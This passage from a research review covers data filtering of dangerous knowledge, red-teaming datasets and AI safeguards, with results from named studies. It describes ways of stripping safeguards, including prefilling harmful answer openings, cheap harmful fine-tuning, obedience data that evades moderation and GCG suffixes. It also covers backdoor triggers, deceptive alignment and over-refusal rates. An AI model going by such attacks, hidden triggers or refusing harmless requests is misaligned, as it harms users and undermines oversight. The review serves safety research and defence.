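Even permitted data restored some of the lost ability. After the researchers trained the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on measurements of non-viral proteins only, its average correlation with laboratory results on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed well ahead. In Deep Ignorance, by contrast, training on unrelated text restored nothing. The results probably differ because measurements of non-viral proteins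 teach the same task, while Wikipedia articles teach little about the proxy topics.

Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, all of the same design, and for less than a third as many steps as the original models of that design. The effect of filtering was still growing when they stopped, so longer training might have increased it. They measured how well the models predicted viral proteins, not their ability to cause harm, and their estimate excluded the cost of finding the data.

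### Why the two results seem to disagree

O'Brien and colleagues call the durability of their filtered models state-of-the-art, while Maiwald and colleagues say that filtering is not durable. In computing terms, however, the two results are close. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the longest retraining run in Deep Ignorance took

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 13 exaFLOP

The largest protein model needed 14 to 24 exaFLOP to recover. The training that the language models resisted might therefore not have been enough to restore the protein model either. Much of the disagreement comes from different standards of comparison. O'Brien and colleagues compare filtering with other safeguards, which fail much sooner, while Maiwald and colleagues compare the cost of undoing the filtering with what an attacker can afford.

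The data available for retraining also differed. Viral protein sequences are mostly in public databases, already in the format the model needs, so Maiwald and colleagues could give the model exactly what their filter had removed. No such database exists for dangerous knowledge in ordinary language, so O'Brien and colleagues had to use papers on the right subjects, which did not necessarily contain the answers to the test questions.

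The kind of model may also affect how long removed knowledge stays out. A protein model learns patterns that many related sequences share, so it can improve on a whole family at once. A language model answering a question about a particular experiment may need a fact that appears in only a few papers. If so, lost facts would be slower to restore than lost patterns, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

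How long removed knowledge stays out can depend even more on how researchers measure recovery. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, an "unlearning" method that disrupts a finished model's representation of a subject. Loss masking took 3 times as many tokens as RMU, and token removal took 13 times as many. With every method, larger models needed less retraining as a share of their pretraining compute, but the share fell fastest for RMU.

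Glarou and Jaggi used a similar test, and their document-filtered model with 1.03 billion parameters recovered after only about 100,000 tokens. The three most different results are:

| Study | Model | Measure of recovery | Retraining compute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Language, 6.9 billion parameters | Answers to biology questions | 13 exaFLOP | Still resistant at the end |
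| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein, 3 billion parameters | Loss on viral proteins | 14 to 24 exaFLOP | Recovered |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Language, 1.03 billion parameters | Loss on medical papers | 0.0006 exaFLOP | Recovered |

The models in the first and last rows differ in size, subject and training, but these differences seem too small to explain a more than 20,000-fold gap. The choice of measure probably explains much of it. Training on medical papers teaches a model their layout, phrasing and common terms as well as medicine, and all of these lower its loss. The unfiltered comparison model learned from educational web pages and got no extra training on medical papers. A filtered model could therefore match its loss while still knowing less medicine. Tests of factual answers are less prone to this problem, so they are better evidence of whether dangerous knowledge has returned.

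Despite these results, filtering alone is not a sufficient safeguard for an open model. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers and governments may also need to control access to the models or to the data for retraining them. One finding supports controlling the data. When the researchers removed only certain virus families, performance fell mostly on those families, so the models had not made up for the missing data by learning from related viruses. Restricting access to a family's sequences might therefore prevent people from restoring a model's ability with that family, provided the sequences are not already public.

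### Routing dangerous text into removable parts

Filtering removes dangerous text from the training data, so nobody can use the resulting model for advanced virology, not even a laboratory working on vaccines. To serve both that laboratory and the public, a developer would have to pretrain two models. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train one model on the dangerous text while keeping what it learns from that text separate from the rest of its knowledge.

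Gradient routing is a technique from 2024. Training ordinarily adjusts every parameter in a model using a gradient, which gives the direction to change each parameter so that the model predicts the text better. In gradient routing, the label on the text determines which parameters change. If text labelled as virology mainly changes one part of the network, virology knowledge should collect there, and the developer can delete that part afterwards.

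*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) presents an improved version, selective gradient masking, and tests it on a model trained on Wikipedia with biology as the target. It compares the method with two filters, one that removed only biology articles and one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. For the same performance on general text, selective gradient masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. It also gave a better trade-off than filtering when some labels were wrong.

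Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once, in work by the research company AE Studio with Anthropic. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer of the network. With four subjects, a layer's output for an input h is

output = core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + … + m₄ × module₄(h)

Each m is 1 if the module is switched on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on a virology paper, it uses both the core and the virology module to predict the text. The module always learns from the paper, but the core learns from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). On general text, the core always learns, and a random module is sometimes switched on so that the core learns to work with or without it.

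Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion general tokens and 160 million on virology, cyber security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. They measured ability by a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training at which the unfiltered model reached the same loss / its full training

A ratio of 1 means the model matches the unfiltered one, and a ratio of 0.5 means it is only as good as the unfiltered one was halfway through training. GRAM's results were close to those of models trained on filtered data on general text, retained subjects and removed subjects. The researchers needed five training runs to cover five combinations of subjects by filtering data, but only one run with GRAM.

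That single run gives 16 versions of the model, because each of the four modules can be switched on or off, as Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains. Virology performance stayed the same when Roland and colleagues switched on all four modules, although the model had never trained with all four on. They also tried LoRA, which adds small sets of trainable weights to a finished model. It did about as well as GRAM for one subject at a time, but got worse when they combined several.

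GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering appeared when the researchers hid half of the labels. The filtered models learned from unlabelled dangerous text as if it were harmless, and reached a compute ratio of 0.85 on subjects they were supposed to lack, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. Roland and colleagues switch on every module for unlabelled text. They think a module that already specialises in virology absorbs most of what an unlabelled virology paper teaches, but they have not confirmed this. The test is somewhat unfair to filtering, because a developer would normally run a classifier over the whole corpus instead of leaving half of it unchecked. The hidden labels were also random, whereas real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of text.

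The evidence on durability is more limited. Roland and colleagues retrained each model on about 500,000 tokens per subject, some 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used. GRAM resisted this retraining about as well as filtering did, while an unlearning method applied after training mostly failed. Both GRAM and filtering became more resistant as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. But the retraining set stayed the same size while the pretraining sets grew, so the retraining became weaker relative to pretraining, and Roland and colleagues say they expected this pattern.

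They also ran only one model at each of the two largest sizes, and they note in their summary that larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. GRAM can protect an open model only if the developer deletes the modules before publishing it, since anyone who received them could switch them on. Nobody yet knows whether post-training would preserve the separation between core and modules. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

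### Training against the dangerous text

Glarou and Jaggi also make use of the removed text, but to make the subject harder to learn later. Their method, DETER, starts with their medical document filter. The researchers set aside the most medical quarter of the text it removes. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered corpus, they take one suppression step on this text. Leaving aside details of the optimiser, the program that applies the updates, the two kinds of step are

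ordinary step: parameters − η × gradient

suppression step: parameters + c × η × gradient

Here η is the size of an ordinary step and c is the strength of suppression, which was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest. The plus sign makes the model worse at predicting medical text. The ordinary steps afterwards can repair accidental damage to the model's knowledge of other subjects, but the filter leaves it little chance to relearn medicine.

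The researchers then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers:

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
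| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

Undoing DETER took about 20 times as much retraining as undoing document filtering alone at the largest model size, and 3 times as much at the smallest. DETER modestly increased loss on other subjects. In the largest model, answer loss was 0.59 above the unfiltered model's on biology and 0.16 above on general knowledge, compared with 0.44 and 0.03 for document filtering.

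A model's performance just after training poorly predicted how well the removal withstood retraining. At 521 million parameters, RMU left the model slightly worse at medical questions than DETER did, but the RMU model recovered with a tenth of the retraining that the DETER model needed. The optimiser settings produced a similar mismatch. An optimiser keeps running averages of past gradients to steady its next step, and Glarou and Jaggi kept separate averages for ordinary and suppression steps. When they used shared averages instead, medical loss was far higher at the end of pretraining, but almost all of the difference vanished within a few steps of retraining. Sharing averages also badly damaged the model's performance on biology.

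The timing of suppression involves a similar trade-off. Starting 60% of the way through pretraining generally made medicine harder to relearn than starting at the beginning, but at 521 million parameters it also damaged biology more. At that size, starting early kept about 85% of the added resistance to relearning.

DETER also makes the classifier's mistakes more serious. A harmless document removed by a filter is absent from training, but if it ends up in the suppression set, the model trains against it. Glarou and Jaggi did not test how much this matters. Medicine is a broad subject with plenty of clear examples, while a narrower target such as weapons biology would offer fewer, and more of them would overlap with ordinary biology.

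In absolute terms, the protection was slight, since every model in the experiment recovered. The most resistant one needed only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of its pretraining, and training on that many would cost about four cents at the prices Maiwald and colleagues assume. Glarou and Jaggi claim only that suppression increases the training needed to relearn. They did not compare DETER with gradient routing. They also tested no model above 1.03 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the twentyfold gain would hold for a model large enough to be dangerous.

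## Curated and red-teamed datasets used after pretraining

Filtering the pretraining text mainly limits what a model knows. Most developers rely on post-training to shape how it behaves, using datasets that are tiny compared with the pretraining corpus. They get much of this data from red teaming, which means trying to make a model behave badly and recording the failures.

### Why developers split the work

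Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) write in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that the safety of current models depends heavily on post-training. Under this approach, a model gains its abilities from a web-scale corpus, then learns how to behave from a small curated dataset.

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021), then at OpenAI, made an early case for adjusting a model after pretraining. They pointed out that desirable behaviour differs between applications, and that developers cannot train a large model from scratch for each one. It is also hard to find enough pretraining text that reflects the desired behaviour.

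They chose eight sensitive topics and wrote down the position the model should take on each. On human appearance, for instance, it should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective. They then wrote 80 questions, which a professional writer answered in 40 to 340 words each. Seventy covered broad subjects such as history and government policy, and ten targeted topics on which the model had done badly.

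Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters on these 80 answers. The models then wrote less toxic text, and human raters rated their answers closer to the chosen positions. The largest models changed most. To check whether good writing alone explained the result, they also fine-tuned models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, which reduced toxicity less. On most capability tests, the largest model stayed within 1% of its original accuracy.

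Some biases changed instead of disappearing. The words the models most often used for women now included "independent", but also "tomboy". The test questions covered the same eight topics as the training data, in the same format, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would respond to users who try to trick them.

### How a failure becomes training data

Red teaming supplies examples of such tricks. It needs a model that answers, so developers cannot apply it directly to a pretraining corpus. They use it mainly in post-training and to train classifiers, in a repeating process:

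1. People or other models write prompts meant to provoke a harmful answer.
2. The developer records each prompt and answer, and people or a model grade the harm.
3. A person or model writes a better answer, or marks the less harmful of two existing ones.
4. The developer retrains the model on these records, and the attackers try again.

An invented record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
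| Prompt | Asks the model to play a kindly doctor and write a sick note for a healthy student who wants to miss an exam |
| Model's answer | Writes the note and signs it with a doctor's name |
| Trick | Role play |
| Grade | Harmful, mild; category: fraud |
| Better answer | Declines to forge a note, and offers to help the student ask for a later exam date |
| Harmless look-alike | Asks the model to play a doctor and explain when a patient needs a sick note |

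Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers in the United States for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Each worker held open-ended conversations with a model, which gave two replies at every turn. The worker picked the more harmful reply, and at the end of each conversation rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

Anthropic used the workers' choices to train a preference model that gives more harmful replies lower scores. The workers did not write better answers themselves. In rejection sampling, the assistant generates 16 replies and shows only the two that the preference model ranks as least harmful. In reinforcement learning, the preference model's scores serve as the reward.

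The assistants trained by reinforcement learning became harder to attack as their size increased from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters. The other assistants showed no such trend. The assistants that used rejection sampling were the hardest to attack at every size, but they tended to resist attacks by being evasive, which makes an assistant less useful.

Ganguli and colleagues let the workers decide what counted as harmful, and about 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the attacks. The dataset therefore reflects the judgement and imagination of a fairly small group. The researchers also did not know the workers' expertise, so the attacks are probably a poor test of harms that only a specialist would recognise.

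*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), by researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere, automates much of the process. The researchers started with real conversations where chatbot users had tried to get around safeguards. GPT-4 found about 105,000 instances of users doing this, which the researchers grouped into 5,700 distinct tactics, such as wrapping a harmful request in humour. A language model then rewrote plain harmful requests using two to seven tactics at a time, and classifiers dropped rewrites that had strayed off topic or become harmless.

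From these the researchers built WildJailbreak, a public training set of about 262,000 prompts with answers:

| | Harmful prompts | Harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 50,050 | 50,050 |
| Disguised | 82,728 | 78,706 |

GPT-3.5 wrote refusals for the harmful prompts and helpful answers for the harmless ones. The researchers released the set because developers of leading models kept their safety training data private, even when they published the models' weights.

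### Attack success and over-refusal

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests in a test with which a model complies. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Suppose a developer tests a model on 200 harmful requests and 100 harmless look-alikes, before and after safety training:

| | Harmful requests answered | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused | Over-refusal rate |
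|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 of 200 | 30% | 2 of 100 | 2% |
| After | 10 of 200 | 5% | 12 of 100 | 12% |

Developers need both the attack success rate and the over-refusal rate, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0%. Neither rate measures how often a model fails in everyday use. If one in 100 ordinary harmless requests resembled a harmful one, an over-refusal rate of 12% on these look-alikes would affect only about one ordinary harmless request in 800.

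A low attack success rate can also give too much comfort, since an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeded independently 2.4% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 30 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.024)³⁰ ≈ 52%

### How much the examples improve conduct

To test WildJailbreak, its makers fine-tuned the Llama 2 base model with seven billion parameters on about 300,000 general instructions, from which they had removed refusals. They then trained other copies with different parts of WildJailbreak added:

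| Safety data added | Direct harmful requests answered | Disguised harmful requests answered | Disguised harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Harmful prompts only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Direct prompts only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Disguised prompts only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |

The model trained only on harmful prompts refused more than half of the disguised harmless ones. Every disguised prompt in its training data had been paired with a refusal, so it had probably learned to refuse anything disguised. Adding disguised harmless prompts to the training data almost eliminated these mistaken refusals. Training on direct prompts alone taught the model very little about disguised ones.

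The full set did little harm to the model's general ability. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to everyday instructions, fell from 75.9% to 74.6%, while its score on MT-Bench, a test of longer conversations, rose from 5.84 to 6.29.

The disguised test prompts came from the same process as the training data, so the results are probably too favourable. On "Do Anything Now" prompts, a family of jailbreaks that users had written and shared, the full set lowered attack success from 66.0% to 14.0%. This is a large improvement, but 14.0% is still much higher than the 1.7% in the table.

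Quality and format matter as well as quantity. When the researchers instead used a mixture of older public safety sets, including Anthropic's, the model answered 66.0% of direct harmful requests, more than it did with no safety data. They suspect this is because some of these sets were meant for preference training. The better of two replies in such a set can still be a poor example to copy.

Training on as few as 2,000 examples from WildJailbreak noticeably improved a model's behaviour. Getting the model to handle more than 95% of harmful and harmless test prompts properly took up to 60,000 examples, mixed with 150,000 general instructions. Small datasets can therefore change a model's usual behaviour, but covering the many ways of disguising a request takes far more data.

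### Classifiers as an alternative to retraining

Developers can also use red-teamed data to train a separate classifier that screens requests and answers. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes one built from WildGuardMix, a dataset with 86,759 labelled examples for training and 5,299 human-labelled items for testing. The dataset combines synthetic prompts, real conversations and attacks from earlier datasets, including Anthropic's.

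The classifier predicts whether a prompt is harmful, whether an answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. Refusals need a separate label because a harmless answer can still be unhelpful, as when a user asks how to kill a Python process (a running program) and a language model refuses to discuss violence.

Rao and colleagues tested WildGuard as a filter around Tulu 2, an open assistant, using 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, all disguised. It cut attack success from 79.8% to 2.4%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from none to one (0.4%). A stricter competing classifier, Aegis-Guard-Defensive, left attack success at 12.4% and refused 16.0% of the harmless prompts. However, WildGuard had an advantage because its training data included prompts made by the same method as the test prompts.

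Even people disagree about these labels. Rao and colleagues measured agreement among three annotators on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.72 on whether an answer was a refusal, but only 0.55 on whether a prompt was harmful and 0.50 on whether an answer was harmful. A classifier trained on such labels reflects one team's idea of harm, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that other developers may define harm differently.

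### Why safeguards can be shallow

Critics of the two-stage approach argue that post-training changes little more than how a model begins its answers. Llama 2 7B Chat, the assistant version of Llama 2, began 96.1% of its answers to a set of 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To test the effect of this opening by itself, Qi and colleagues forced the Llama 2 base model to begin its answers to the same requests with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

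This gives post-training an easy shortcut. The probability of a harmful answer is

P(harmful answer) = P(first token) × P(rest of the answer | first token)

Suppose that, before safety training, a model produces the first token of a harmful answer with probability 0.7 and, given that token, the rest of the answer with probability 0.9. It then gives the harmful answer 63% of the time. If training cuts the first probability to 0.01 and leaves the second unchanged, the model gives the harmful answer less than 1% of the time. But an attacker who can supply the first token still gets the rest of the answer 90% of the time.

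Qi and colleagues found signs of this in real models. They compared the token probabilities of assistants and their base models on harmful answers, and the two differed much more on the first few tokens than on later ones. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 7B Chat completed it harmfully 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens. Anyone running an open model can supply the start of an answer, and some companies let their customers do so too.

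The usual training data helps explain the problem. People writing example answers do not start to explain a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal hardly ever begins a harmful answer, so it gets almost no practice at recovering from one.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites two other works that suggest post-training has weaknesses. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that refusal could depend on a single direction in a model's internal activity, and Ji and colleagues (2025) gave a theoretical argument that further fine-tuning pulls a model back towards what it learned in pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* proposes moving safety training into pretraining, so its authors have a reason to stress these weaknesses.

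Red teaming also records only the failures that attackers provoke. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write that neither red teaming nor safety training from human feedback is robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Hidden triggers, like those in the data-poisoning experiments, are a simpler form of the same problem. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless the requests ended in three unusual words. The model gave seriously harmful answers to 4.2% of harmful requests without those words and 63.3% of harmful requests with them.

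### How further training weakens them

If safeguards are shallow, a little further training should remove them. In the 2023 experiments, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The share of test requests that received seriously harmful answers rose from 1.8% to 91.8%. Ten examples removed most of the safeguards for less than $0.20. Another set of ten examples, which contained nothing openly harmful but taught the model to put obedience first, raised the share to 87.3%. None of the moderation tools that the researchers tried flagged this set.

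People can also weaken safeguards by accident. After one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave seriously harmful answers to 31.8% of the test requests. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful may conflict with training it to refuse.

The effect varies greatly between models and tasks. In their 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two assistants with seven billion parameters, Llama 2 and Gemma 1.1, on three harmless datasets and one harmful one. Before fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 1.5% for Llama 2 and 1.8% for Gemma. The "constrained" columns show a protective method that the researchers devised:

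| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2, ordinary | Llama 2, constrained | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |

Fine-tuning on harmless data barely weakened Gemma's safeguards, and even Llama 2's weakened little when the data was mathematics. Such fine-tuning therefore weakens safeguards substantially for only some combinations of model and data. Deliberate attacks worked on both models.

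These models are old, and current assistants may behave differently. However, *Beyond Safe Data* cites a 2026 study by Li and colleagues in which further post-training and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) still weakened safety.

### Ways to make them last

The constrained method protects the first few tokens of an answer. In ordinary fine-tuning, each token in the training text pushes the model to make that token more likely. Qi and colleagues multiply each push by a weight:

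weight = 2 / (1 + rᵝ)

Here r is the token's current probability divided by its probability in the original assistant. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely, and a larger β makes it shrink faster. For the second to fifth tokens, β is 2, so a token that has become ten times as likely gets a weight of about 0.02. For later tokens, β is 0.1, and the same increase gives a weight of about 0.89. The model can therefore learn a new task while largely keeping the way it begins its answers.

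The protection lowers performance on some tasks. Llama 2's accuracy in mathematics was 37.4% with constrained training and 41.7% without it. On the other two harmless tasks, it lost less than two points. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can enforce the method, but people who have downloaded the weights can train without it.

Qi and colleagues also tried to deepen the refusals. They wrote 256 examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then breaks off into a refusal, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on these together with ordinary instructions. When they supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the attack succeeded 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. The success rate of GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the prompt, fell less, from 36.5% to 18.4%. The larger gain came on the attack that more closely resembled the new training data.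 The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The model was also more resistant to harmless fine-tuning, but harmful fine-tuning could still undo its safety training.

A simpler remedy is to mix safety examples into the fine-tuning data. When Qi and colleagues added 250 of them to Alpaca in 2023, the share of seriously harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. Adding 1,000 did no better (22.1%), and the model was still less safe than before fine-tuning.

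The added examples need not be about safety. In *Robustifying Safety-Aligned Large Language Models through Clean Data Curation*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024) rewrote ordinary answers to make them more predictable to a model. They had noticed that safe answers are more predictable than harmful ones to safety-trained models, and hoped that training on predictable text would strengthen this preference. When they trained Llama 3 8B on a dataset in which 5% of the examples were harmful, adding an equal amount of rewritten text lowered attack success from 81.5% to 23.5%. The result applies to post-training and not to a web corpus, because the data consisted of questions and answers from sets such as Alpaca, although Liu and colleagues call this stage pretraining.

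All of these remedies change the later stages of training. A developer can also put refusal examples into the pretraining text, as Maini and colleagues did for SafeLM. They also tested the model after fine-tuning it on harmless data.

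## Whether a cleaner corpus makes a model easier or harder to steer

A model can follow a rule against abusive or dangerous answers only if it can tell which answers the rule covers. Removing harmful text from pretraining data may make the model produce less of it, but may also make the model worse at recognising such text, and so harder to control afterwards. For instance, when Maini and colleagues trained on safe text alone, attacks succeeded more often.

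In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford credit a 2021 essay by J. Wu with the intuition that filtering may work less well than teaching a model the dangerous material and then how to respond to it. The reasoning is that post-training uses relatively few examples, so the model has to extend a rule to new cases. This requires a concept that groups those cases, such as racism or weapons advice, and the model forms most of its concepts in pretraining. If a filter removed most examples of the concept, the model would apply the rule unreliably.

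This argument could fail in several ways. A model might learn what racism is from text that describes or condemns it. It might also learn to decline whatever looks unfamiliar, without knowing why a request is harmful. And a developer can use a separate classifier, such as WildGuard, to recognize harmful content, and that classifier can be trained on different data from the main model.

### What toxicity filters take away

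In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters to measure how common choices about training text affect a model. To test toxicity filtering, they started from a version of C4 without its usual word filter. They scored each document for toxicity from 0 to 1 with Jigsaw's Perspective API, a classifier trained on comments from online forums, and removed documents above a threshold. They also tried the inverse, removing the least toxic documents.

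To test recognition, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of toxic text and then gave it new ones. The table shows average changes relative to the model trained on all of C4:

| Filter | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognition of toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (removes scores below 0.06) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Threshold 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
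| Threshold 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output, but the models trained on cleaner text were worse at recognising toxicity, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. The trade-off was fairly mild down to a filter threshold of 0.5. Lowering it to 0.3 reduced toxic output by a further 17 points but nearly tripled the loss in recognition. Removing only the most toxic 2% of documents did not reduce toxic output.

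Most of the loss in recognition came from hard cases. With the strictest filter, scores on Toxigen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. On the last round of DynaHate, a set of adversarial examples, they fell from 84.2 to 75.6. A filtered model may therefore seem to recognise toxicity well but do worse when someone tries to disguise it.

Longpre and colleagues trained only one model for each filter, so some of the smaller changes could be due to chance. Their two sets of scores for the unfiltered C4 model differ by 1.9 points on one of the recognition tests. But recognition got steadily worse as the filter tightened, both on C4 and on The Pile, which makes the overall trend more convincing than any single figure. The results for toxic output have a different weakness, because the researchers used Perspective both to filter the text and to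 judge what the models wrote. Any kind of toxicity it misses would stay in the corpus and go uncounted in the output.

Stricter filters also hurt question answering on unrelated subjects. Longpre and colleagues suggest that this may be because the models had less text to learn from. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the inverse filter removed 8% of the text and question answering improved. The toxicity filter may also have removed useful writing. Documents that Perspective rated as highly toxic were on average 2.5 times as long as others in C4. Text with high toxicity scores also tended to score higher on quality, as books, for example, contain well-edited prose along with swearing and sex.

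For the same reason, filtering for quality can make a model more toxic. Removing low-quality text from C4 raised toxic output by 7% to 11%, depending on the threshold. But removing the highest-quality text instead also raised it by about 10%, so a single scale of quality does not explain the effect.

C4's word list performed worse than the classifier because it removed more of the text (21% versus 14%) for nearly the same reduction in toxic output (25.6% versus 23.8%).

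Longpre and colleagues conclude that when developers choose pretraining text, they should care more about a model's ability to recognise toxic text than about its toxic output, because they can reduce toxic output later in other ways. The researchers did not test whether these later methods work better on models trained on more toxic text.

### Adding abusive text to a clean corpus

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this by adding abusive text to the training data. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters, on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content. 4chan's share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. They kept the amount of C4 constant, so the training set grew from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture.

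Adding 4chan text did little harm to general ability. When models were trained on equal numbers of tokens, MMLU accuracy rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% when it made up 20% of the data, then fell to 31.4% when it made up 25%. These scores are not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so they are weak evidence of a benefit. Average accuracy on eight other tests stayed at 51% to 52%.

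The researchers then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. They prompted the models to write respectful and unbiased text. They used inference-time intervention, often called steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it writes. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on example answers and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

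They measured toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100, using prompts from Toxigen and from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished passages chosen to provoke toxic continuations. They also measured loss on ordinary web text to check for damage to the model's general ability. The best mixture for steering contained 10% 4chan text:

| Method | Clean corpus: Toxigen | Clean corpus: RealToxicityPrompts | Clean corpus: loss | 10% 4chan: Toxigen | 10% 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
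|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

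The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model without any intervention, but less toxic when both were given any of the methods in the table. Above 10% 4chan text, toxicity under steering began to rise again, though it stayed below that of the clean model. Li and colleagues say that developers would have to find the best share of such text for their own models by experiment.

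Comparing the models at the same steering strength exaggerates the advantage, because medium and strong steering did more damage to the model trained on 4chan text. It is fairer to compare them at similar losses. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model gave losses of 2.85 and 2.88. The 4chan model was still far less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8), but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). With lighter steering it did better on both. Weak steering brought it to 20.1 on RealToxicityPrompts at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model needed medium steering to reach 20.4, at a loss of 2.72.

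The DPO result is less open to this objection, because the losses were almost the same. DPO barely affected the clean model's score on RealToxicityPrompts, but cut the 4chan model's from 46.1 to 13.0. DPO is also closer to how developers usually train assistants. With supervised fine-tuning, the gain was only about two points on each test.

Li and colleagues also tested the models against GCG, the string-searching attack. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 harmful requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. This difference has a standard error of about five points, so it could be due to chance. The strongly steered 4chan model also predicted ordinary text much worse, so it may have failed to give some harmful answers because it was less capable.

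### Why more examples might help

The proposed explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity. If h is the activity at one point in the model and v is a direction pointing away from toxicity, steering replaces h with

h′ = h + α × v

Here α is the strength of the push. But a model has more concepts than dimensions to store them in, so their directions overlap. If another concept has direction u, with u and v both of length 1, the push also changes that concept by

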